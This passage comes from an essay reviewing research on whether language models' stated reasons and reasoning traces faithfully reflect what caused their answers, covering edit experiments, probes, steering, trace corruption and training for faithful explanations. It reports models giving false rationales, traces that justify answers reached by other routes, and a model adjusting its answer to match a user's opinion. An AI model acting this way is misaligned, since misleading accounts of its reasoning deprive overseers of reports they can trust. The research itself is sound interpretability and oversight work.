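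On an interventionist account, this is good evidence that the names caused the error, because changing them alone nearly removed it. It does not show how the names had this effect inside the model, and Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that it does. They define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that further prompts can test, and they explicitly exclude accounts of the model's internal computation or of the training data that produced the behaviour.

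The investigator, not Gemma, wrote that explanation. A model's own explanation can be quite different. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses, about as often as if it had picked two shows at random. The show's popularity therefore had no visible effect in that position. Like the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right, the model gave an ordinary reason for its choice and did not mention position.

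Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models' own explanations helped observers predict the effects of CHIVE's edits. None of the five observers predicted better with explanations from Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-397B than with the conversation alone. This doesn't necessarily contradict the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, because their study used routine classifications of people described by a few features. Karvonen and colleagues used long, messy conversations that CHIVE had selected because the model did something unexpected.

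Both results could be right, because a model's stock explanation may work well for ordinary behavior and fail when the behavior has an unusual cause. If so, a high score on routine cases would give little reason to trust the model's explanation of an incident.

### Tools that read activations

A model's activations might help predict how an edit will change its behaviour, even if its own words do not. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim about the effect of an edit, such as that renaming the parameters would change Gemma's description of the range. Opus had to estimate the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points.

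Opus first did this from the conversation alone, and then with one of three tools that read activations:

- An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* is trained to describe in ordinary language what an activation represents.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into a small number of active features. Each feature comes with a short label.

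None of the tools helped. For claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone (chance is 0.5) and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with two of them. The researchers tried different settings and had another model spend a night improving the instructions for each tool, but found no benefit.

Part of the difficulty is that a description of what a model represents need not include what caused what. The researchers examined the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. Only three of these claims (0.6%) had a description, among those Opus selected, that stated outright that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Vaguer clues were more common, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could tell from the conversation.

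Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus supposed that Gemma had thought of a well-known name, and wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without the autoencoder, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

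Other researchers value these tools mainly for suggesting explanations that nobody has thought of. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested such an explanation. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, which listed the tool's explanation among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. A frontier model's guesses may therefore be enough to start an investigation, and the harder task may be finding out which guess is right.

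The researchers did not let the tools change prompts or activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict. Their result therefore counts against reading activations with these three tools, not against internal interventions. It also concerns naturally occurring behaviour, though similar tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers train a model to hide a behaviour and others try to uncover it.

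### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

CHIVE's experiments can also teach a model what affects its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B their own responses and asked whether particular edits would change them. They trained each model on roughly 40,000 such questions, using the measured results as the correct answers.

Both models then did much better on conversations they had not seen, coming close to Opus 4.8. They also improved on planted hints, which this training had not included. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in nearly every case that removing the hint would change its answer. Afterwards, on the forum posts, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the hint mattered and 9% of those where it did not (false alarms). On the exam questions, its false-alarm rate was still 53%. The larger model seldom gave false alarms, but even after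 training it predicted a change for only 11% of the forum hints that mattered and 45% of the exam hints that did.

Anyone who can run the model can try the edit, so answering yes-or-no questions about edits has little practical use in itself. An open-ended explanation would be more valuable, because it could name a cause that nobody had thought to test. After the researchers trained the models to write such explanations, the larger model got better at recognising when a hint had influenced it, but the smaller one did not. The new explanations helped weaker observers predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

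### Whether models have privileged access

A model has *privileged access* if it can draw on information about its own internal state that an outside observer lacks. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If any sensible explanation were enough, the replacement should help observers as much as the original. The table gives the normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family. The last column divides the second gain by the first.

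| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanation was consistently better, but another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The other model had no access to the first one's activations, so its explanation could not have been a report on them. For GPT-5, at most 4.3 points of the 35.9% gain could be evidence of privileged access. A sensible account of why someone might give that answer is enough to produce the rest.

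Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage as a sign of privileged access. This advantage can't come entirely from models consulting their reasoning traces, since the Gemma models don't write any and still had a small advantage.

Another possible explanation is that the replacement explanation came from a model that agreed about one case but may have had different general assumptions. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how recently she had joined, while Sonnet's mentioned her pay, junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a similar employee with more education and longer service. GPT-5.2's explanation predicted GPT-5.2's answer about this second employee better than Sonnet's explanation did. But if GPT-5.2 generally treats short service as a warning sign, it could have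 written its explanation from general assumptions about why people leave, without any access to how it had reached its first answer.

A fairer comparison would use an outsider that knows the model's habits. Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 questions about how edits affected Qwen's behaviour. They then did the same with questions about Llama. If either model had useful privileged access, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Instead, each model's behaviour was predicted equally well by both models.

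Other results conflict. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Binder and colleagues found no privileged access in hint tests with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, while Li and colleagues found it in hint tests with the same two small models that Karvonen's team used. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, a model may have to learn its general habits before it can use anything more private, which would take more training on varied conversations than on hints.

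On this evidence, most, and perhaps all, of the predictive value of a model's explanations could come from knowledge of its general habits. The test by Karvonen and colleagues used small models and yes-or-no predictions, so it can't rule out that larger models have some privileged access when they explain themselves. This may not matter to an instrumentalist, who can use whichever explanation predicts best, including an outsider's. It matters more to a realist, because a reason that a model infers from its usual habits is most likely to be wrong when something unusual caused the answer.

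Even if a stated reason let researchers predict the effect of every input edit, it might not settle the realist's question. When the authors' names are hidden, a researcher can distinguish a model that checks the tests from one that guesses the authors only by changing something that happens after the model receives its input.

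## Testing a stated reason by intervening on the trace or the internals

When the company hides the authors' names, the test-checker and the author-guesser give the same verdict on every input. To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine or change what happens between the input and the verdict. She can alter the reasoning trace, read the model's activations with a probe, or change them.

### Altering the written trace

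Suppose the review model's trace includes a note that a code change has no tests. A researcher changes the note to "tests are present", leaves the code alone and lets the model continue. If the verdict switches to "accept", it depended on the note. If the model still rejects the change, the note may not have affected the verdict, or the model may have rechecked the code and found the note wrong.

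Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, turned this idea into four tests. They gave a chat model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions, then cut its trace short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, replaced the whole trace with dots, or had another model reword it.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find the share of the population that own at least four. The model originally chose the right answer, 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, which made the result in the trace 6%, a figure not among the options. The altered trace led the model to choose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

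The model's reliance on the trace varied widely across tasks. Its answers with the full trace and with no trace differed more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots in place of a trace did not make the model more accurate, so the benefit of a trace did not come merely from having more tokens to compute with. Rewording the trace also made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the larger model did, perhaps because the larger model could answer more of the questions without one.

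Those models are now old, but researchers still use the design. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adds small random amounts to the numbers in a trace to separate "true-thinking" steps, which affect the answer, from "decorative" ones, which barely affect it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps at different positions and removes everything after the corrupted step.

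Lanham and colleagues accept, as nostalgebraist does, that a trace can be faithful even if the model had settled on its answer beforehand. They also say that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning. Their mistake test can wrongly count a model as having ignored its trace when the model kept its answer because it detected and corrected the mistake.

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a master's project at Brown University submitted to a conference, examines what models do after such a mistake. The experiment used GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and 256 traces prepared in the model's usual style, each adding two three-digit numbers. The trace for 111 + 435 contains the steps 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546, then repeats the total twice before the model answers the user.

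The researchers altered one number in the trace and looked at what the model wrote next. If they changed "511 + 30" to "611 + 30", a model that adds the written numbers would write 641. Across five steps, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. At one step it only had to copy the total from the previous sentence, and it copied the altered total about half the time.

Repetition in the trace explains part of this. The number 511 appears once as the result of the first sum and again at the start of the second. The model followed the altered number 9.4% of the time when the researchers changed only the earlier copy, 21.1% when they changed only the later one, and every time when they changed both. Similarly, altering only the last statement of the total never changed the answer to the user, while altering both statements changed it 99.2% of the time. The number of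 statements altered would therefore determine whether a researcher concluded that the answer depended on the trace almost entirely or not at all.

Kang and colleagues then introduced an error at one of 12 positions and let the model finish the trace. Two people labelled 60 of the results, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did after the error | People's labels (60 traces) | Claude's labels (3,072 traces) |
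|---|---|---|
| Correction: acknowledged the error and fixed it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: carried the error into a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery: added a needless step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: reasoned from the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one recovery, the trace for 252 + 175 wrongly added 500, and the model then subtracted 325 to reach the correct total of 427. That subtraction is hard to explain unless the model already had the total. Kang and colleagues treat recovery and override as signs that the model was justifying an answer it had reached some other way, and correction and follow-through as signs of real reasoning. The mistake test of Lanham and colleagues does not distinguish corrections from recoveries and overrides, because all three end in the original answer.

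Even a correction is ambiguous. The model may have checked the sum and found it wrong, or it may have computed the final total in advance and noticed that the sum was inconsistent with it. A correction also shows only how the model handles an altered trace, and the model may have produced the original trace differently.

### Reading activations with a probe

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes probes that usually predicted a model's answer before it wrote any trace. Each question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, had two possible answers. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt, separately for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no". Subtracting the "no" average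 from the "yes" average gives a direction in activation space. The more closely the activations for a new question point in that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

A probe's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen question that the model will answer "yes" above a randomly chosen question that the model will answer "no". Across the five models, the scores were at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, between 0.81 and 0.96 for sport, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction.

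These results show that the activations carry information about the answer before the trace begins, but not that the model uses that information. The length-checker's test unit also carried the right information but had no effect on its verdict.

The probes may be detecting a general concept rather than the model's answer. When Cox and colleagues converted the directions into the words they make more likely, some were general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social behaviour. One of their questions describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model could register that something in the sentence is impossible without having settled on an answer, and an observer could still guess the answer from that.

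Even when a model leans toward an answer early, the later trace can still change that answer. In a separate test, the researchers took questions that the models had answered correctly and either replaced the trace with dots or edited it to imply the wrong answer. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, dots changed only 2% to 14% of the answers, but a misleading trace changed 52% to 78%. What the models computed from the question was usually enough to produce the answer without a trace, but a misleading trace often overrode it. On social behaviour, a misleading trace changed only 10% to 38% of the answers. In ordinary runs, the trace agrees with what the model computed from the question, so the answer alone cannot show which one it depended on.

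The same could happen in code review. A model might lean towards rejection as soon as it reads a change that seems to have no tests, and then use its trace to search the remaining folders. If it finds none, the probe's prediction will be right, but the search will still have mattered, because finding tests would have changed the verdict.

### Changing activations

Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe directions affect answers by *steering* the models, which meant adding a multiple of the direction to the activations at every token after the prompt. They steered towards "no" when the model had correctly answered "yes", and towards "yes" when it had correctly answered "no". They report that this flipped the answer in over half of cases.

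That figure needs a comparison, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model until it guesses, and a guess between two options is wrong half the time. The researchers therefore also pushed by the same amount in random directions at right angles to the probe's, which flipped up to about half of the answers. Pushing in the probe direction flipped more answers in every model, and the gap was clearest in the two largest, which random pushes affected less. This is good evidence that the probe directions influence the answer. But the steering continued while the model wrote its trace and its answer, so the experiment does not show that the state before the trace had already determined the answer. Changing only the activations at the end of the prompt would test that more directly.

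Some steered traces contained false claims that supported the new answer. For example, one model defended "telling on people" by equating it with whistleblowing. Other traces contained correct reasoning but gave an answer that contradicted it. One model worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then concluded that it was the newest of the three. Cox and colleagues argue that in such cases the steering must have changed the answer without going through the written reasoning.

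This seems right for those cases, but they were a minority. GPT-5-mini classified the traces, and the researchers reported its labels for a random sample of 200. It labeled 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that did not follow, 47 as having false premises that supported the conclusion, and 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. The last group looks more like a general breakdown in reasoning than a hidden route to the answer.

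The method worked much worse on GPT-OSS-20B, the model Kang and colleagues studied. Probes predicted its answers well only for anachronisms, and even there steering had almost no effect. Cox and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length depend more on what they write. They also accept that their steering method may be too weak to control such models.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) changes narrower parts of the activations by removing individual features, both when the model answers directly and when the model writes a trace first. Features that were active in both conditions accounted for essentially all of the effect on the answer, and features that appeared only with a trace added nothing. This suggests that the model uses mostly the same internal concepts in both conditions. It does not show that the trace has no effect, because the written words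 may still help to activate those concepts.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein used two prompts for the same school mathematics problem, one with worked solutions to other problems and one without. Copying features from the first prompt into the second made the right answer more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. They conclude that traces make reasoning more faithful in large enough models. However, they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any working, so the result is stronger evidence about worked examples than about traces.

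### When the test changes the mechanism

GPT-OSS-20B often disregarded an altered number, but that doesn't show that it disregards the correct one. It might normally use the number in the trace and rely on other sources only when that number looks wrong. Kang and colleagues tested this on the second sum in the trace, 511 + 30, where the model had followed an altered 511 only 21.1% of the time.

In one experiment, Kang and colleagues left the written number alone and copied the activations for the altered number into a single layer. The model mostly gave the altered total when they used any layer from 5 to 19, and mostly gave the original total when they used an earlier or later one. They think that the early layers detect that the number conflicts with the rest of the trace, and that later processing then relies on it less. On this account, a change in the middle layers comes too late to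 be detected but early enough to affect the sum, and by the last layers the answer is already set.

Their other experiment intervened on *attention*, the part of a transformer that controls how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. They recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other addition problems with unaltered traces, then forced the model to use those patterns on the 256 problems with the altered number. The model gave the altered total 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it computed its own attention patterns.

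Forcing a borrowed attention pattern on a model might distort its behaviour whatever the pattern was, so the researchers repeated the experiment with patterns recorded from 20 altered traces. The model then gave the altered total only 14.7% of the time, which means the increase to 73.3% depended on using patterns from ordinary runs. In those runs, attention seems to lead the model to use the number written in the trace. When that number is altered, the model redirects its attention, and the step loses much of the influence that a researcher is trying to measure.

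At the step where the model copies the total, both kinds of frozen attention pattern made it follow the altered number less often. This is strong evidence that altering the number changes the mechanism, at least at this step. It is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on the step in an ordinary run, because freezing attention is also an intervention, and Kang and colleagues suspect that borrowed patterns do some general damage. Most other steps showed a weaker effect, and the study covers only addition, mainly in one model.

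How the model marks a number as suspect is also unclear. Other researchers had found a direction in activation space that makes models backtrack more, and Kang and colleagues took it to represent something like doubt. When they subtracted it, the model followed the altered number 56.6% of the time, up from 21.1%. But on average, the activations for altered and unaltered numbers hardly differed along that direction.

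### Backup causes

Backup routes of the kind behind the Hydra effect create the same difficulty. Imagine a reviewer with a main route that rejects changes without tests, and a backup that rejects short changes but works only when the main route is off. Let *T* be 1 when tests are missing, *S* be 1 when the change is short, and *R* be 1 when the reviewer rejects it. *M* and *B* are 1 when the main route and the backup are on:

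- *M* = *T*
- *B* = *S* × (1 − *M*)
- *R* = *M* + *B*

For a short change without tests, *M* is 1, *B* is 0, and the reviewer rejects the change only because tests are missing. If a researcher sets *M* to 0, *B* becomes 1 and the reviewer still rejects the change, so she might wrongly conclude that missing tests played no part. To detect their effect, she has to set *M* to 0 while holding *B* at 0, its value in the original run. *R* is then 0, and the reviewer accepts the change.

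Freezing attention keeps the model from gathering information differently when a number changes, much as holding *B* at 0 keeps the backup off. Altering both copies of 511 works similarly, because it leaves the model no correct copy to fall back on. Each method produced a large effect where a single alteration had produced a small one.

Kang and colleagues say that in the backups earlier researchers had found inside language models, the second route did the same job as the first, so the model's behaviour stayed the same. They argue that the switch they found matters more to users because it changes whether the trace faithfully describes how the model got its answer. It is also much easier to trigger, since one wrong digit is enough.

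After a number in a written step was altered, GPT-OSS-20B often gave substantial probability to both the original number and the altered one, so the written step and some other source were both influencing the output. Such a step is therefore "causal" or "decorative" only to a degree. Davidson's driver signals or waves for one of the reasons he has, but a model's answer may have several causes whose weights vary from problem to problem.

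Interventions can also lead to the opposite mistake. Kang and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues, who showed that changing a state that normally plays no part in an answer can activate a dormant route and alter the output. A changed verdict therefore shows that the state can affect the verdict, but the researcher needs further evidence that it did so in the original run.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

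Even an intervention that changed only its target might not single out one explanation. Suppose a model rejects a change when the programmer updates the code or its documentation, but not both. It might check whether she updated at least one of them and whether she updated both, and reject the change if only the first check succeeds. Or it might look separately for new code with old documentation and for new documentation with old code, and reject the change if it finds either. These procedures give the same verdicts but have different intermediate steps.

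Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether internal interventions can decide between such procedures. They trained networks on simple logical functions, including this one, called "exclusive or". The networks were small enough to list and check every candidate explanation. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they tried only two procedures and found that each perfectly matched more than one set of neurons under interchange interventions.

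They then started from the network instead of from a procedure. Many different parts of it could compute the function on their own, and each part had several interpretations that fitted its activations. A realist can't dismiss these explanations as different wordings of the same one, because they differ on which steps the network performs or where in the network those steps happen.

This matters more when the stated reason is more detailed. "Because you updated only one of the two" is compatible with both procedures, so a realist may be able to accept it without knowing which one the model uses. A long trace that sets out the checks in order describes only one procedure, and the interventions might support a trace describing the other equally well.

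A related problem is how to map the words of an explanation onto the network's activations. Most researchers assume that networks encode information *linearly*, meaning roughly that a weighted sum of activations is enough to read it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that the definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and that there is growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly. Researchers who assume linearity may therefore miss a real cause, but if they allow mappings of any complexity, the test may become vacuous, as it would for Block's lookup machine.

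Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including the pragmatic one that an explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. This applies an instrumentalist standard to the model's internals, and it suits an engineer who only needs a reliable way to change the output. It will not satisfy a realist who wants to know which steps took place, since two incompatible accounts of them cannot both be true.

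Philosophers of science also defend a pluralism in which explanations coexist because they answer different questions or leave out different details. Stated reasons often coexist in this way, but pluralism does not remove the conflict here, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations that address the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way.

A realist can instead adopt stricter criteria or demand several independent kinds of evidence. For example, she might accept only simple mappings and require an explanation to predict the network's errors as well as its correct answers. This should eliminate some rivals, but she needs a better reason for choosing these criteria than that they leave only one explanation, since the simplest mapping could still be wrong. Méloux and colleagues could list every candidate explanation for their tiny networks, but nobody can do this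 for a large language model, so nobody knows how many rivals remain.

### What a realist can verify

A realist with access to the review model's weights can still learn a good deal about the stated reason "because it has no tests". She can run an interchange test while holding possible backup components at their original values, compare the result with random changes of the same size, and include cases where missing tests don't coincide with rival causes such as length. If the verdict changes as the stated reason implies, she has good evidence that missing tests made a difference to that rejection.

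She can also discover that the stated reason is misleading. In the author-guesser, swapping the value for missing tests would change the verdict, but not if she also held the "outsider" state fixed.

A researcher who intervenes on a model's trace or internals cannot establish that nothing else contributed to the output, or that her account of the intermediate steps is the only one that fits. If a single intervention doesn't change the output, she learns little unless she has ruled out backup mechanisms. To conclude that a step in a trace had no effect, she would need to alter every copy of the information it contains and check that the model had not compensated in some other way.

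This is much easier with a short arithmetic problem than with a software agent, whose trace may run to many pages and repeat the same fact in dozens of places. Changing activations also requires access to the model's internals, which Cox and colleagues and Kang and colleagues had because they used open models. When a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can edit prompts and sometimes traces, but they depend on the developer for any test of the internals.

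## When stating a reason changes later behaviour

A stated reason can be false when someone gives it but still help others predict her later behaviour, because she starts to act on it. Suppose a human reviewer rejects a code change because she dislikes its author, but tells him, and believes, that she rejected it because it lacks tests. The next week, she remembers what she said and rejects a friend's untested change. When the first author resubmits his change with tests, she feels bound to accept it. The missing tests were not why she first rejected his change, but anyone who believed they were can now predict her decisions.

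### Reasons as commitments

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, the philosopher Uwe Peters argues that explaining a decision often prompts people to think and act in ways that confirm the reasons they gave. AI explanation systems don't regulate themselves like this. Peters uses the difference to answer the argument that machines should not have to be more transparent than people. Even if brains and networks are equally hard to inspect, he argues, human decisions can be more transparent and trustworthy.

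Peters's argument fits a wider view of self-knowledge, the *agency model*, which the philosopher Victoria McGeer proposes, citing Richard Moran for a similar view. On this model, a reviewer who says that she cares about tests has authority because she can make it true that she does, rather than because she can observe her own mind more accurately than anyone else. She has "maker's knowledge" of her attitude, as an architect might know the plan of a house without surveying it. But a sincere declaration is not enough. If she keeps approving untested code from her friends, her colleagues will stop taking her word for what she cares about.

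*Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (Strijbos and de Bruin, 2015) applies a view of this kind to confabulation, in which people sincerely give false reasons. Most philosophers think that confabulation undermines a person's authority because it misrepresents her mind at some earlier time. Strijbos and de Bruin object that this treats self-description only as mind-reading, when it also helps to regulate the mind. For example, if a shopper wrongly says that she chose her stockings for their knit, and checks the knit from then on, her stated reason shapes her later choices even though it was false of the first one.

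A realist can accept all this and still hold that the reviewer's account of the first rejection is false, because her later behaviour doesn't change what caused it. Only her later rejections fit her stated reason. An instrumentalist is interested in whether her rejections follow the pattern that the reason describes. They now do, so an instrumentalist may say that the reason has become true enough.

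*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) makes a related argument about law. It identifies four purposes of giving reasons: improving decisions, supporting due process, confirming that a human agent is responsible, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Reasons serve these purposes through their effect on a human decision-maker, so the paper concludes that explanations given to an AI system's users fail at the first three or are unsuited to them. These explanations are very effective at strengthening authority, which the paper considers dangerous because people and machines could use them to manipulate users.

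### How a model could come to fit its reasons

A tool that highlights the snow in a photograph to explain a classifier's output does not change the classifier. A language model writes its own reasons, and those reasons and its behaviour could come to match in three ways.

In the simplest case, the model's stated reason becomes part of its later input. If the review model writes "because it has no tests" and then receives a second change in the same conversation, it processes that sentence along with the new change. An author-guesser might then give more weight to the tests themselves, as the human reviewer did. Someone could check this by submitting the second change with and without the earlier sentence. A reasoning trace can influence the model in the same way within a single answer. The influence lasts only while the text remains in the input, so a new conversation starts without it unless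 somebody supplies the text again. Models also do not always follow what they have written, as the experiments with altered sums showed.

The other two ways involve training, which changes the model's weights and so carries over to new conversations. Developers can train a model's explanations to fit its behaviour, or its behaviour to fit its explanations. Both differ from the human case because the developer, not the model, sets up the process that corrects mismatches.

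### Rewarding traces that predict

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train reasoning traces to fit behaviour. By a faithful trace they mean one with high simulatability, and the observer is another model, the simulator. With planted hints, the training works like this:

1. The researchers add a hint to a two-option question, such as the user's opinion or a leaked answer key. They run the model with and without the hint.
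2. The simulator reads the hinted question, the trace and the answer, then predicts the model's answer without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its trace, for example to admit that the hint influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to write one that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
4. The researchers train the model towards traces that led to correct predictions and away from those that did not, and then repeat the process.

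Nothing in this procedure penalises the model for following hints. It only rewards traces that make clear whether the model did so.

Hase and Potts score the traces by combining the share of influential hints that the simulator detects with its false-alarm rate, which is the share of uninfluential hints that it wrongly blames:

score = √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

If the simulator took a model's traces at face value, the model would score zero whether its traces always attributed its answers to the hint or never did. Training raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. The score also improved on kinds of hint that the researchers had kept out of training. Instructions alone were much less effective,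 even when they described the test to the model.

The gain was only about two points when Hase and Potts replaced the hints with more general edits. For these edits, a language model wrote questions related to the original, for instance by changing "most" to "least". The researchers kept only the questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator would have to rely on the trace.

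On the law questions and one of the two ethics sets, this small gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict without the trace, not from better traces. The trace's contribution to the simulator's accuracy did rise on the logic questions, from 1.5 to 2.4 points, and on the other ethics set, from 1.5 to 3 points. Training on related questions brought no improvement on a test of general knowledge.

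Hase and Potts also found no transfer between hints and related questions. Training raised Qwen3-235B's score from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a fake programmer's comment marking an option as incorrect. Hints against an answer still changed 18% of the model's answers, compared with 22% for hints in favour, so the model did have influence to report. It seems to have learned to acknowledge certain kinds of influence without learning in general to say what influenced it.

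One example shows why a better prediction may not settle the realist's question. A prompt describes a woman who ate a doughnut her husband was saving, asks whether this was morally unacceptable, and adds that the user thinks not. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted the user's opinion in its trace, called the act minor and answered "no", without saying that the opinion had affected its answer. After training, its trace argued that such disregard is typically unacceptable, then stated, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and the model again answered "no". The new trace correctly implies that the model would answer "yes" without the user's opinion.

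The model may now be reporting a deference that it previously left out, or training may have given it a new procedure of writing that it will defer and then following that sentence. In the second case, the trace would accurately describe the new procedure but give little evidence about what produced the original "no". A researcher could investigate by deleting the sentence about deferring and letting the model continue. If the answer changed to "yes", the sentence would be contributing to the model's "no".

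### Explaining a model that has since changed

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) include questions closer to the realist's concerns. They used interpretability methods to find what a model's internal features respond to and how copying in activations from another prompt changes its output. They also recorded how removing a hint changes its answers. They then trained models to state these results.

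Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were both trained to explain Qwen3-8B, to test whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right result, including the new answer if there was one.

| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Copying in activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
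| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training accounts for most of the improvement, but Qwen also beat Llama by a wide margin on hints. Qwen could do this without observing its own processing. To say what it would answer without the hint, it can work through the question, which it will tend to do the same way as before. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) distinguishes this kind of self-simulation from self-knowledge.

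Another model can share this advantage. When Li and colleagues tested descriptions of the features inside Llama-3.1-8B, that model scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. But the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, which is not significantly different from Llama-3.1-8B's own score. Li and colleagues think a model does better when its activations are similar to those of the model being explained.

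All these explanations describe the model as it was before the training, and training changes it. Karvonen and colleagues, who trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, point out that the correct answers used in training go out of date as the behaviour drifts. In one run they added a penalty for responding differently in ordinary conversations, and the model's behaviour then changed only about as much as it would from storing its weights at lower precision. Developers could therefore add this training at the end, when they no longer want the behaviour to change.

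Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's explanations can sometimes keep up with changes in its behaviour without new training labels. They recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a hint, then trained it to state those effects while penalising changes in its behaviour. Its behaviour still drifted somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time, although training had used only the old explanation. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals of user requests. Without the penalty, the behaviour drifted much further and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

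The new behaviour might have been easier to describe. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the drifted one. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, while the drifted model was right about itself roughly 88% of the time.

They also gave the model new behaviour to explain. During the explanation training, it learned answers to multiple-choice questions about an invented science, but saw no explanations of how hints affected those answers. It still described the effects of hints correctly for 90.5% of those questions and 79.8% of similar ones it had never seen. A model trained without the invented science did no better than chance at explaining the new behaviour. Explanations also tracked changes in behaviour caused by more ordinary training data, including warm, empathetic replies of a kind that makes models more likely to agree with users.

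This is encouraging for a realist who wants to know whether the link between explanation and behaviour survives further training, but it only partly answers the question, because the explanation training ran alongside the other training and may have kept renewing the link. It doesn't show whether the link would survive if a company taught its model to explain itself and then retrained it for another purpose without further explanation training.

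It is also unclear why the explanations track the model's behaviour as it changes. Guo and colleagues suspected that the labels must stay close to the model's current behaviour throughout training. When they made some labels wrong, the explanations still tracked the behaviour if at least 70% of the labels matched it, but not at 60%. However, when they increased the size of each training step, the behaviour drifted far from the labels, and the explanations shifted more strongly towards the new behaviour even as their overall accuracy fell. Each model also answered only one fixed kind of question, about one kind of influence, which is much easier than explaining an unexpected action in its own words.

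### Making the behaviour fit the words

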